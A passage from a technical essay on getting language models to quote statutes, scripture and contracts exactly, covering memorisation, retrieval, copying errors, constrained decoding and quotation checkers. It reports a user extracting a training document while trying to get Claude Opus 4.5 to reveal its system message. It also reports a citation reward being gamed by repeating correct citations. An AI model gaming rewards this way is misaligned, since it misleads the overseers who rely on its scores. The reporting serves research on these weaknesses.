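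None of these studies ran the most obvious experiment for fixed texts, which is to have a model recite passages with a known reference text and say whether each is exact. Models seldom express doubt unprompted. In *IslamicLegalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained only a few times, mostly on one of the thirteen tasks.

### The document that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss tried to get Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to print its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. According to his account, quoted in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025), some outputs included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss was used to models hallucinating parts of their system messages, but this section looked unusually specific. He regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference he found was one dropped parenthetical.

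Weiss then recovered a 14,000-token document about the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he had several instances of the model reconstruct the text together.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. So the model had recalled a training text at length but misidentified its source, presenting it as part of the instructions in its context. In this case, agreement between samples was a better guide to whether the model was recalling the text than the model's own account of where it came from.

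Askell was more guarded about accuracy, writing that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document". The Decoder applies "pretty faithful" to the version that Weiss published, while Willison quotes her as describing the extractions in general. In either case, her statement does not confirm that the text is verbatim or even near-verbatim, since it gives no number of errors.

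Outsiders can't count the errors because the version used in training isn't public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), released in January, is a later text, and Askell had said in December that the document was still changing. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published version at over 35,000 tokens, two and a half times the length of the recitation. Anthropic's mission, stated at the start of both, is to "develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" in the recitation and to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition" to powerful AI in the published text. Scoring the recitation against the January text would count Anthropic's revisions as the model's mistakes.

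The ten matching responses were good evidence that the model had stored something. If a passage has only 20 places where two words would do equally well, a model composing it afresh would match an earlier version at all 20 about once in a million attempts. This assumes the model was sampling with normal randomness, because near-greedy decoding would make the responses match anyway. The later reconstruction by several instances is weaker evidence if any of them worked from another's draft.

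But all ten responses came from the same weights, so they could have contained the same error if training had left a wrong word in those weights or mixed two drafts of the document. The parenthetical, for example, probably belongs in the text and one response skipped it, but only Anthropic's copy could confirm that.

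## Teaching a model the text or giving it the text

A developer who wants a model to quote statutes correctly can train it on them until it has memorized the wording. Or software can find the right provision and put it in the model's input when someone asks for it, so the model doesn't need to have memorized it. Xu and colleagues describe a long-running debate over which approach is better for legal AI. Statutes change more slowly than most knowledge and carry more authority, which makes them better candidates for memorization than news, for example.

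Xu and colleagues lean towards retrieval. They call it a practical necessity because models recall so little, and say their memory test is "not a call to embed all legal knowledge" in a model. They also think current search tools are bad at finding statutes, and that further training could make models less dependent on search. They didn't test the two approaches against each other.

### Drawing out what a model has stored

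The simplest approach is to ask the model for quotations, as Weller and colleagues did in 2023 with their "according to" prompts. On QUIP, their measure of matching 25-character sequences, whole Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% against Wikipedia, while documents from a general collection scored 17.0%, so a low score can occur without deliberate quotation. Adding "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised ChatGPT's score from 24.1% to 26.5% on questions that called for long explanations, and from 32.8% to 34.3% on real search queries. Across all the models tested, the best prompt raised the score by 5% to 105% relative to its starting value.

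Asking for a quotation could make answers less accurate. One prompt included a claim to have found results on Wikipedia and ended with "Here's a direct quote:". It raised ChatGPT's score on the search queries by one point, but the share of correct answers fell from 32.9% to 27.6%.

Quote-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the preference for quotation into the model's weights. The model writes several answers to the same question, and software ranks them by QUIP score. The software then pairs answers of similar length whose scores differ by more than a set amount. If the lengths weren't similar, the model might learn to prefer short or long answers instead of quotations. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method, then adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

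The method can only reinforce wording that the model already sometimes produces. If none of the model's answers contains the correct text of an article, ranking them won't teach it the article.

### Training on the statutes themselves

*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* describes a more direct attempt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model from Alibaba, on 51,236 questions and answers about labour law, including requests to recite statutes. Training went through the set eight times and took about 22 days on four graphics cards. The researchers then asked the trained model, LaborLawLLM, to recite 3,165 provisions, given the law and article number of each. In a separate task, models had to identify the provision that applied to a described dispute and give its full text. The table gives ROUGE-L scores.

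| Model | Recite a named provision | Give the provision for a described dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-turbo | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| LaborLawLLM | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before the training | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |

Training nearly tripled LaborLawLLM's recitation score, but Hunyuan-turbo, a general model from Tencent, scored higher without that training. LaborLawLLM's score for described disputes fell by half. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's habit of answering with a short citation. This suggests that it had learned to write out a provision when someone named it, but not when it had to identify the provision itself.

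It isn't clear whether the training examples included the provisions in the test. If they did, 0.56 is a modest result after eight passes. If they didn't, the model can hardly have learned the wording from them, and most of the gain must have come from learning the expected format and the style of labour statutes. The number of provisions the model recited exactly would help settle this, but ROUGE-L doesn't measure that.

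Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, used a stricter measure, counting a citation as correct only if the name of the law, the number of the provision and its wording were all right. Their test has 1,988 questions about Chinese law, and the models chose which statutes to cite. GLM4, a 9-billion-parameter model, got 6.5% of its citations right. Training on about 16,000 questions and answers raised this to 26.9%, and three further rounds raised it to 38.4%. That is more than twice GPT-4o's 16.0%, but most of the citations were still wrong.

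In each further round, the model answered the training questions again. Hu and colleagues dropped the questions that it now answered well and paired each remaining wrong answer with the correct one. DPO can widen the gap between the two answers just by making the wrong one less probable. This is a weakness when the wording is fixed, because there are endless other wrong answers. The researchers therefore added a term that directly raises the probability of the correct answer, token by token. The final figure was 38.4%, compared with 32.9% for DPO alone.

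They also compared training with retrieval, but only by how closely whole answers matched the reference answers. Giving GPT-4o three statutes found by a search tool raised its ROUGE score from 0.266 to 0.281 but lowered its METEOR score, a similar measure, from 0.348 to 0.337. The share of citations with the right wording would have been a much better measure.

### Rewarding correct citations

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used the same kind of check as a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The software extracts every statute citation from the model's written reasoning and finds the real provision closest in meaning to each one. It accepts a citation if the name and number match that provision and the quoted words occur in the official text.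 The reward is the share of citations it accepts.

When the researchers kept this reward on throughout training, the model learned to repeat itself. Suppose an answer has two correct citations and two false ones, which earns a reward of 0.5. If the model repeats the correct ones until there are eighteen, the reward rises to 0.9, although both false citations remain. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model followed this pattern. The table also shows results from when the researchers switched the reward off once it stopped improving performance on a separate set of cases, and went back to the best saved version of the model.

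| | Before | Reward always on | Reward switched off in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |
| Score for applying the right statutes | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |

Repetition was probably only part of the effect, as the model also seems to have learned to invent less. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.5 false citations per answer before training and 0.8 with the reward always on. This estimate is rough because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages.

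The check accepts any words that occur in the official text, so a model can pass by quoting half a provision. This loophole matters more for quotation. If a statute says that a court shall grant an application unless the applicant has already received compensation, a model that stops before "unless" gets full credit. A reward for quoting fixed texts would have to require the whole provision, or at least the whole sentence, and count each provision only once.

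### When the legislature changes the text

An amendment makes even a perfectly memorized text out of date. Until 1 December 2023, the last condition of Rule 702, the US rule on expert witnesses, was that the expert "has reliably applied the principles and methods to the facts of the case". Since then, the condition has been that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods. If a lawyer had asked for the rule a week after the change, any model that finished training that summer would have given the old condition, which judges and textbooks had been quoting since 2011.

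The developer could train the model further on the new wording, but this wouldn't delete the old wording. The new wording would have to become more probable than a version the model had seen in thousands of documents. The developer shouldn't try to erase the old wording either, because a lawyer writing about a 2022 trial needs the rule as it stood then. The model would have to learn both versions and choose between them by date.

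Xu and colleagues' collection of dated statutes suits this, because training examples made from it can include the date. Most other training documents don't have such labels. A judge who quotes "Rule 702" seldom says which version, so the reader has to work it out from the date of the case.

Updating a stored copy is much easier than retraining a model, since it only requires adding one file and recording its effective date. Training on a few amended provisions would take far less than 22 days, but the developer would have to check that the update hadn't damaged the model's memory of other provisions. Ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, but they can paste in the current rule.

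### How a model copies

When a text is in the input, the model can reproduce it without having stored it. Part of the mechanism is well understood. Language models contain components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Researchers at Anthropic found that some attention heads, which they named induction heads, locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more probable. For example, if the input contains "shall be applied to satisfy" and the model has just written "shall be applied", induction heads raise the probability of "to".

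Copying a text from the input is easier than recalling it because copying doesn't depend on how often the text appeared in training. A model can copy a law passed yesterday, or even a random string of letters. The provision number is also a much better cue, because it is right beside the text in the input.

Repeated phrases can cause copying errors. If paragraphs 2 and 5 of an article both contain "the competent authority may", a model copying paragraph 2 could continue with the end of paragraph 5 and omit everything in between. Scribes who copied scripture by hand often made the same mistake, which scholars call parablepsis. Models can usually avoid it by matching a longer stretch of text, but legal drafters also reuse long stretches, so the error can still occur.

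### Errors over repeated edits

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how well models preserve documents while editing them, using real accounts, recipes, subtitles and other documents from 52 fields. They told a model to make a change, such as splitting a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, and then to reverse it. If the model made no mistakes, this would restore the original document. They repeated this with various changes until the model had made 20 edits, each in a new conversation. The table gives the percentage of content preserved.

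| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three were among the best models available in April 2026, but all three companies have since released stronger ones.

These figures come from edits that involved sorting, calculating and reformatting, which are harder than reproducing a text unchanged, so models should do much better at plain copying. But the scores measure whether the content was preserved, not the wording. Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg in a recipe doesn't lower the score, and neither does reordering the ingredients, so a model could get a perfect score on a document in which it had changed many words.

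The losses slowed over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing content at the same rate as in the first two edits, it would have ended with about 56% of the content preserved instead of 71.5%. Still, a good score after two edits was a poor guide to the final score. GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% after two edits, but GPT-5 ended at 48.3% and Kimi at 64.1%.

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, which makes them hard to catch by spot checks. If a model reformats a treaty of 100 articles and damages three, someone who checks ten articles at random will miss all three about 73% of the time.

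Laban and colleagues tested four models with a basic set of tools, and the models did worse than without them, by an average of 6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3%. A model that can search and replace doesn't have to rewrite the rest of the document, but these models mostly used the tools to write out whole files again, although GPT-5.4 used code more often than the weaker GPT-4.1. Someone using a model to help prepare a commentary on a treaty would be wise to paste the articles back in from the official copy at the end.

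### The pull of familiar wording

Copying should be hardest when the input differs slightly from a text the model has memorized. An early sign came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, Memo Trap, models had to depart from famous sayings. For example, they were told to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and given the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The larger models of the time were more likely to choose "fonder", presumably because they had memorized the proverb better.

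Those models are now very old, and current ones follow instructions much better. Memo Trap also supplied only one word of the altered saying, whereas a model quoting an amended statute has the whole text to copy from. The tendency to revert to the memorized wording is probably far weaker today, but there is no obvious reason why it would have disappeared.

A simple model shows why even a weak pull could matter. Suppose that at an amended word, copying adds *c* to the score of the new word and memory adds *m* to the score of the old one. If no other word is in the running, the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

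$$P(\text{old word})=\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m}+e^{c}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c-m}}$$

If copying is ahead by 3, the old word has a probability of about 4.7%. In an article with five independent amended words, the chance that at least one reverts is about 22%. If copying is ahead by 7, that chance falls to about 0.5%. These numbers are made up, and real values would vary from word to word. Where the old and new texts agree, copying and memory support the same word, so these errors occur only at the amendments, which are likely to be what the reader wants to see.

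Suppose the lawyer pastes in the new version of Rule 702 and asks the model to quote it in a brief. The old and new versions of the last condition both begin with "the expert", but the new one continues with "'s opinion" and the old one with "has". If the model writes "has", it can no longer follow the pasted text, because "the expert has" doesn't occur there, so it continues from memory with "reliably applied". Both versions then have "the principles and methods", so the model goes back to copying, and the quotation starts and ends correctly but has the repealed words in the middle.

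If a model copying a 1,000-word article included five words from the old version, its ROUGE-L score would hardly change. A better test would have current models copy recently amended laws, and would score only the amended words. It should include similar changes to obscure laws that the models haven't memorized, to separate errors caused by memorization from ordinary copying errors.

### When the software supplies the wrong text

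Perfect copying doesn't help if the input contains the wrong text. Xu and colleagues recorded that DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong provision for Article 82 of China's Securities Law. Renumbering contributed to the error. The model gave a takeover provision that was Article 82 in the 1998 law, but a 2005 revision moved it to Article 89.

Software can prevent this by first selecting the law as it stood on the requested date, then looking up Article 82 in that version. A web search does neither step reliably, because old and new versions have the same title and number, and the older page may have more links to it.

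The software can also find the wrong provision, which is more likely when the user describes a problem instead of naming an article. For example, a tenant may write that the landlord kept their deposit, while the law refers to the return of security. In GPBam, search methods missed most of the provisions needed for the exam cases. Hu and colleagues suspect that retrieval helped so little in their 2025 experiment partly because the search results were poor. They suggest that the supplied statutes may also have conflicted with what the model had already learned.

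Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but it also adds similar passages that the model can confuse with it. Laban and colleagues found that models preserved documents less well when the input also contained related but irrelevant files, and that the harm grew over repeated edits.

A third problem is that retrieval systems usually cut documents into pieces of a few hundred tokens before searching them. If the pieces are 300 tokens long and an article has 450, its last paragraph may be in a piece that the search doesn't return. The model may then quote the incomplete article as if it were the whole, or complete it from memory. Completing it from memory is worse, because the answer mixes official text with a reconstruction and both appear to come from the linked source. Cutting the text at article or verse boundaries avoids this.

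### Which texts suit which approach

For statutes, treaties and technical standards, supplying the text is a better way to get the wording right than training the model to memorise it. Legislatures amend statutes, treaties exist in several official languages, and the public web contains too little of most paid standards for a model to learn them well. An engineer who has bought a standard can put the relevant pages into the model's input if the licence allows it.

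The best texts to teach a model are short ones that never change and people request constantly, such as the King James Bible or the Qur'an in a single Arabic reading. Models already know much of the King James Bible from ordinary training, and more training could fill the gaps. But these texts are also the easiest to give the model. The Qur'an has fewer than 80,000 words, so even an offline app can store a copy. Teaching the exact wording makes most sense when only the model is available, for instance when a user runs it without other software.

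Training on statutes may be more useful for finding the right provision than for quoting it. In one of the labour-law tasks, models read the facts of a real case and predicted which provisions the court had cited, and another language model graded the answers. LaborLawLLM scored 0.43, compared with 0.29 for the same model before training, and no other system scored above 0.35. A model like this could identify the article, and software could then fetch the current text.

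## Software that guarantees or checks exact wording

A model given the right text can still misquote it, because it has to copy the text out. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models whole contracts and asked for particular clauses word for word in JSON, a structured format. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced exactly the right output 56% of the time, and three small models averaged 14%. An answer also failed if the clause started or stopped in the wrong place or the formatting was wrong, so these scores don't measure copying alone. But the small models also copied only 55% of random strings of characters exactly.

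Software can take over the copying, restrict what the model is able to write, or check the quotation afterwards.

### Inserting the text by reference

To insert text by reference, a developer divides the official text into units, such as articles or verses, and gives each one an identifier. The model is given the units with their identifiers. Where a quotation belongs, it writes only the identifier, which an ordinary program replaces with the stored text. Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with naming a pattern like this Deterministic Quoting.

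When a model writes an identifier and a program inserts the matching stored passage, the wording is always identical to the stored copy, even if the model wasn't trained on the text. If the identifier doesn't exist, the program can report an error instead of showing an invented passage. But the model may write the identifier of the wrong passage.

Anthropic offers a version of this for its Claude models. According to the *Citations* documentation, the software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. The model writes references in a standard format, and the software converts each one into a location and the words stored there. In the May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that these citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents.

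The guarantee covers only the extracted words. In Anthropic's example, the model's answer uses its own wording, "the grass is green", and the source sentence appears in a separate field. The feature doesn't check text that the model puts in quotation marks in its own part of the answer, so a developer who needs exact wording should display the extracted field. For PDFs, that field contains the text the software extracted from the file, so any extraction error would appear in the quotation.

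Dividing statutes into sentences is risky because the exception to a rule is often in the next sentence. Developers can avoid this by supplying each article as a separate block, which the software doesn't split, so the model can only cite the article in full.

Other companies' citation features do less for exact wording. A file citation from OpenAI contains the file's identifier, name and position in the answer, but none of the source text. According to OpenAI's *File search* documentation, the service returns the retrieved passages only if the developer asks for them. For developers who build their own search, OpenAI's *Citation formatting* guide explains how to have the model write line numbers, such as L1-L22, for a program to read. Displaying the stored lines would give the same guarantee as insertion, but the developer has to add that step. Cohere's citations, described in *RAG Citations*,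 link parts of the model's answer to their sources. Each citation's "text" field contains the model's words, so a developer who displayed it in quotation marks could be publishing a paraphrase.

*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes a document-editing system in which a model writes new text where needed and otherwise gives commands to copy numbered lines from the original. With the correct line numbers, the software produced the right document in all 482 test cases. When Liu randomly moved the ends of each range by up to one line, only 15.48% of the documents came out right. In a statute, such a shift could cut off the last line of an article or add the first line of the next. Citing whole articles prevents this, but a wrong number then produces the wrong article in full.

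The same design works for audio. *Muslim* (Elnawasany, 2026) describes an Arabic voice assistant that never generates recitation of the Qur'an. When a user asks for a verse, the software bypasses the language model and plays a recording of a human reciter.

### Allowing only words that are in the text

In constrained decoding, the model writes the quotation itself, but the software restricts it to wording in the reference collection. Before the model generates each token, the software finds the tokens that could come next in the collection and sets the probability of all others to zero.

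Suppose the collection has three clauses:

1. The court shall grant the application.
2. The court may refuse the application.
3. The minister may grant an exemption.

The software can store the clauses in a *prefix tree*, in which clauses share a path until their words differ. If each word is one token, the tree allows the following.

| Written so far | Allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | The |
| The | court, minister |
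| The court | shall, may |
| The court shall | grant |
| The court may | refuse |
| The minister | may |

After that, each path has only one continuation until the clause ends. The model can't write "The court must" or "The court may grant", because no clause begins that way.

*ChopChop* (2025) defines two properties of such a system. It is *sound* if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and *complete* if everything that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being produced. For quotations, soundness means that the system never misquotes the collection, and completeness means that it can quote any passage in it. A system can lose completeness if it discards all but the forty most probable tokens before applying the constraint, since the correct token may not be among them.

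A system with both properties can still quote the wrong clause. Suppose a user asks about the duty to grant applications, and after "The court" the model gives "must" a probability of 0.5, "may" 0.3 and "shall" 0.2. Without the constraint, greedy decoding would write "The court must grant the application", which has the right meaning but uses "must" instead of "shall". With "must" blocked, it picks "may", and the only permitted continuation is "refuse the application", so the system quotes a different rule word for word.

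Beam search, which keeps several candidates, can avoid this. Suppose the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.9 after "shall", but "refuse" only 0.05 after "may". The "shall" path then scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the "may" path 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the software chooses the right clause. The comparison has to use the model's original probabilities, because rescaling them at each step would give "refuse", the only word allowed after "may", a probability of 1 however poorly it fits.

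Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, used beam search so that a model wouldn't get stuck after a bad start to a quotation, and switched to greedy decoding for the free text between quotations. DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), made a similar switch. Special markers showed when the model was quoting, and the software blocked tokens only then.

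### Quotations that can start anywhere

The prefix tree above only allows quotations that begin at the start of a clause. A developer could add a path from every word, but the tree would get large quickly. For a 100,000-token code, writing out the text from each of the 100,000 starting points to the end would take about 5 billion tokens.

An *FM-index*, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000, sorts a text so that any sequence in it is easy to find. *MindRef* (2024) illustrates this with the string CABAC. A program adds an end marker, #, then writes out every rotation of the string and sorts the rotations alphabetically, with # first. The index keeps only the first and last columns of the sorted list, in compressed form.

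| Row | Sorted rotation | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #CABAC | # | C |
| 2 | ABAC#C | A | C |
| 3 | AC#CAB | A | B |
| 4 | BAC#CA | B | A |
| 5 | C#CABA | C | A |
| 6 | CABAC# | C | # |

In each row, the last letter is the one that comes just before the first letter in the original string. To find BAC, the software works backwards from C, which begins rows 5 and 6. Of these, only row 5 ends in A. That A is the second in the last column. Copies of a letter appear in the same order in the first and last columns, so it is also the second A in the first column, which is in row 3. Row 3 ends in B, so BAC occurs in the string.

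The lookup finds the letter before a sequence, but a model needs the token after it. Building the index on the reversed text solves this. In the three-clause example, the index would then let a quotation begin with "may" and continue with either "refuse" or "grant".

*Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) reports that an FM-index is usually much smaller than the uncompressed collection, which the system then doesn't have to store. The time to list the possible next tokens depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, not the size of the collection. Jain and colleagues designed their system for collections of a billion tokens, and *LegalSearchLM* (2025) applies the same kind of index to court cases.

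In a large collection of documents, many short phrases occur somewhere, so a short exact quotation does little to identify its source. *1-PAGER* (2023) describes software that narrows the possible sources as the model writes. After the model writes "Ten Commandments", the software allows further keywords only from documents that contain that phrase. A Bible app could similarly restrict the model to one translation, which would prevent blends of the King James Version and its successors.

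The guarantee also depends on what the developer puts in the index. One of the indexes that Jain and colleagues used contained short standalone statements that another language model had produced from Wikipedia. In their example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" becomes "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter". This rewriting makes passages easier to find, but a quotation from such an index exactly copies the model's wording instead of Wikipedia's. An index of a fixed text therefore has to contain the official wording.

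### Knowing where to stop

With a simple rule that allows only words from the source, the model still has to work out where the requested passage begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues tested one such rule on the three small models, and their average accuracy was almost the same with the rule (51.6%) as without it (51.9%). With the rule, accuracy was zero on contracts, where the clauses had to go inside JSON. The rule probably blocked characters that JSON adds to the contract text, such as a backslash before a quotation mark.

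Their own method, CopyGen, is more flexible. At each step in a passage, it compares the model's score for the next token in the source with its score for the best alternative. Copying errors mostly occur where the two scores are close. In one example, a model copying a random key wrote a lower-case *p* instead of a capital. In another, it stopped after the first sentence of a two-sentence passage. CopyGen learns small corrections to the scores at such points, then copies as many tokens as pass this comparison.

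This raised average accuracy to 70.3%, but accuracy on contracts rose only from 14% to 24%. Ordinary further training raised accuracy on contracts to 95%, and adding CopyGen after that made almost no difference. The models' main problem with contracts was therefore probably choosing the right clause and format, which training can teach. On random strings, CopyGen raised the trained models' accuracy from 81% to 96%, so it may be most useful for text like part numbers in a technical standard. It can't guarantee exact wording, though, because it goes back to generating one token at a time whenever no stretch of the source passes the test.

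### Checking after the model has written

A checker works with any model, because it needs only the finished answer and a reference text. IslamicEval 2025 tested the main steps separately. The table compares the best result on each task with the score a system would get by giving the same answer every time.

| Task | Best result | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations | 90.1 F1 | 36.2 F1, if there are none |
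| Judge whether each is accurate | 89.8% | 70.0%, if all are accurate |
| Correct the inaccurate ones | 68.2% | 67.5%, if none can be corrected |

F1 combines precision, the share of marked text that was marked correctly, with recall, the share of text needing marking that the system marked. Mubarak and colleagues calculated it character by character.

To check a quotation, software must first find it. Models don't always use quotation marks, so the software also looks for cues such as "God Almighty said". Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, got the best result with OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They let it run code to find where each quotation began and ended, because language models are bad at counting characters.

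The checker can also introduce errors. Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues (2025), in *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1*, had a model rewrite each answer with markers around the quotations. The model sometimes changed the text while copying it, so they used an alignment program to map the markers back onto the original answer. Without this step, the model could correct a misquotation, and the checker would approve wording that the user never saw.

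The software then normalizes the text by removing differences that don't count, such as extra spaces. Removing too much hides real errors. Omayrah and colleagues removed all Arabic diacritics, which makes it impossible to tell *rasūluhu* from *rasūlihi* in Quran 9:3, although the second makes the verse blasphemous. In *TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025), removing diacritics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy at judging quotations from 90% to 87%.

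Exact matching checks whether the normalized quotation occurs in the normalized reference text. If it does, the wording is right, apart from differences the developer chose to ignore. The check is almost instant. Al Adel and colleagues store a short code, called a hash, for every verse and hadith, so finding an exact match takes a single lookup.

**Approximate matching** looks for the most similar passage when there is no exact match. This is a good way to find the passage the model may have been quoting, but a bad way to check that the quote is exact. Omayrah and colleagues accepted verses with a similarity of at least 0.9, based on the longest shared sequence. On their development data, this was 91% accurate, compared with 88% for strict matching, because it tolerated different spellings of correct verses. But it would also accept a long verse with "not" missing.

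ElKoumy and colleagues got the best result for judging accuracy by retrieving similar passages and having GPT-4o compare them with the quotation. They told the model to require a word-for-word match for verses but to allow small variations in hadiths. Because a language model makes the comparison, this method lacks the certainty of an exact match. On the development data, it approved nearly every accurate quotation, but about 13% of the quotations it approved were wrong.

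**Correcting or rejecting.** The software can then replace the quotation with the official text, or remove it and tell the reader why. Omayrah and colleagues built the best system in the competition. It looked first for exact matches, then for similar wording, and finally used a model to rank candidates by meaning. It labelled quotations "uncorrectable" if they were too far from any real passage. Al Adel and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the texts and search tools, but it corrected only 61.0%, less than their cheaper step-by-step search.

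### Why repair is so much harder

Software can find a quotation just by recognizing that the model is quoting. Repairing the quotation is harder because the software has to pick the right passage out of thousands and reproduce every word correctly, or decide that none fits. About two-thirds of the misquotations in the test had no original.

Similarity to real verses does not reliably distinguish slips in quotation from inventions. Omayrah and colleagues found that the hardest cases were quotations that shared a theme or story with a real verse but used very different words. Some inventions share only a word or two with any real passage. A low similarity threshold would repair more slips but also replace more inventions with real verses that have little to do with the answer. That may be worse than leaving the invention in place, because the new verse is authentic and will pass any later check.

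The published percentages all fit a test set of 308 misquotations, 172 of verses and 136 of hadiths. If that is the right number, the best system got 210 right, only two more than it would have got by calling every error uncorrectable. It could still have repaired many more than two quotations, since a system that fixed 60% of the correctable errors but wrongly "corrected" 28% of the invented quotations would also score about 68%. Reporting those two rates separately would show whether a repair tool is worth using.

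Software that checks American court filings faces a different problem, access to the source. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 tools for searching legal databases and the web, it caught all the invented cases and 82.6% of the misquotations, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references. Free databases often omit official page numbers. A program with the full text of the right opinion should catch every swapped synonym, so the missed misquotations are probably due more to gaps in access or model errors than to a limit of checking itself.

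### A Qur'an validator without a language model

*A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (September 2026) describes a validator that uses only fixed rules to check transcripts of people reciting the Qur'an. Checking a model's quotations involves the same matching problem.

The program first converts the text to a common spelling. This is hard because the traditional Uthmani script writes some long vowels as a small mark, while standard spelling uses a full letter in some words and nothing in others. A table of 2,290 words handles most of these differences. After conversion, the two spellings are identical for 90.9% of verses. For the other 567, a correct quotation in one spelling would fail an exact comparison with the other.

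The program then searches for a verse that contains all the words, next for one with related word forms, then for one with at least 60% of the words, and finally for similar strings of characters. It passed 122 of 124 tests. Both failures came from replacing *ahad* ("one"), which describes God in verse 112:1, with the similar word *wahid*. In one test, the input was only *wahid*, and the program returned verse 6:19, which contains that word. In the other, the input was all four verses of chapter 112 with the same substitution. The first four words all occur in 6:19, so the program started there and couldn't match the rest. It then reported the whole recitation as verse 112:4 with ten extra words.

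A misquotation of one verse can therefore match another verse exactly. A checker can reduce this risk by comparing the quotation with the verse the model cited before searching elsewhere.

The 16.5% of verses that share their first four words with another verse fall into 369 groups. No search method can tell the verses in a group apart by those words alone, so instead of guessing, Elnawasany's voice assistant, which uses the validator, asks the user to continue reciting.

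The developer wrote the tests and had no separate set for the final evaluation, so the 98.4% pass rate doesn't estimate accuracy in general use. In a further test, the validator identified all 34 real transcripts, but each of them already matched a verse exactly. An earlier score of 99.2% came from a computer that lacked a software package, so the program had skipped its fourth search step and kept running. Anyone who relies on a checker should confirm that every step runs.

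### What exact wording doesn't guarantee

Even a perfect match with the reference text leaves four things open.

All three designs would let a model quote the wrong passage, as long as the wording is exact. For example, a model could quote a sentence from a dissenting opinion as the law, because the sentence appears word for word in the published case even though it isn't part of the court's ruling.

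Software can only compare a quotation with the copy it has. If a legislature has amended an article and nobody has updated the collection, insertion will supply the old wording, constrained decoding will block the new wording, and a checker will flag a correct quotation as an error. If the collection includes every dated version, repealed wording will also pass unless the software checks the date.

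An exact quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. Psalm 14 in the King James Version contains the words "There is no God", but the verse begins "The fool hath said in his heart". An FM-index lets a quotation start after those opening words. Requiring whole verses or articles prevents this cut, but the meaning of a provision can also depend on a definition three articles earlier.

None of these designs controls what the model writes outside quotations or ensures that it paraphrases accurately. The model can quote an article exactly and then misstate it in the next sentence. A checker that penalizes only inaccurate quotations even makes it safer to remove the quotation marks and keep the false statement, as the lawyer did in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

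### Cost and fluency

Insertion is the cheapest of the three methods for long quotations, because the model writes a short reference instead of the passage. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output tokens, although dividing the documents slightly increases the number of input tokens. If the quoted text also has to go back into the model's context, the model can process it all at once. Liu found this 6.8 to 303 times faster than generating the same tokens one by one, for passages of 8 to 512 tokens, with the largest speedups for the longest passages. Retrieving the text first added only about 50 milliseconds to the response time of Elnawasany's assistant in a test of 30 questions.

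Constrained decoding still generates every token, and beam search multiplies the computation by following several candidates. The developer also has to be able to change the token probabilities, which most users of commercial chatbots can't do. Checking varies most in how much computation it needs. An exact lookup needs almost none, while having a large model compare each quotation with several passages can take more than generating the original answer. The software also has to hold back the answer until the check is finished, or the reader may see a false quotation before the correction arrives.

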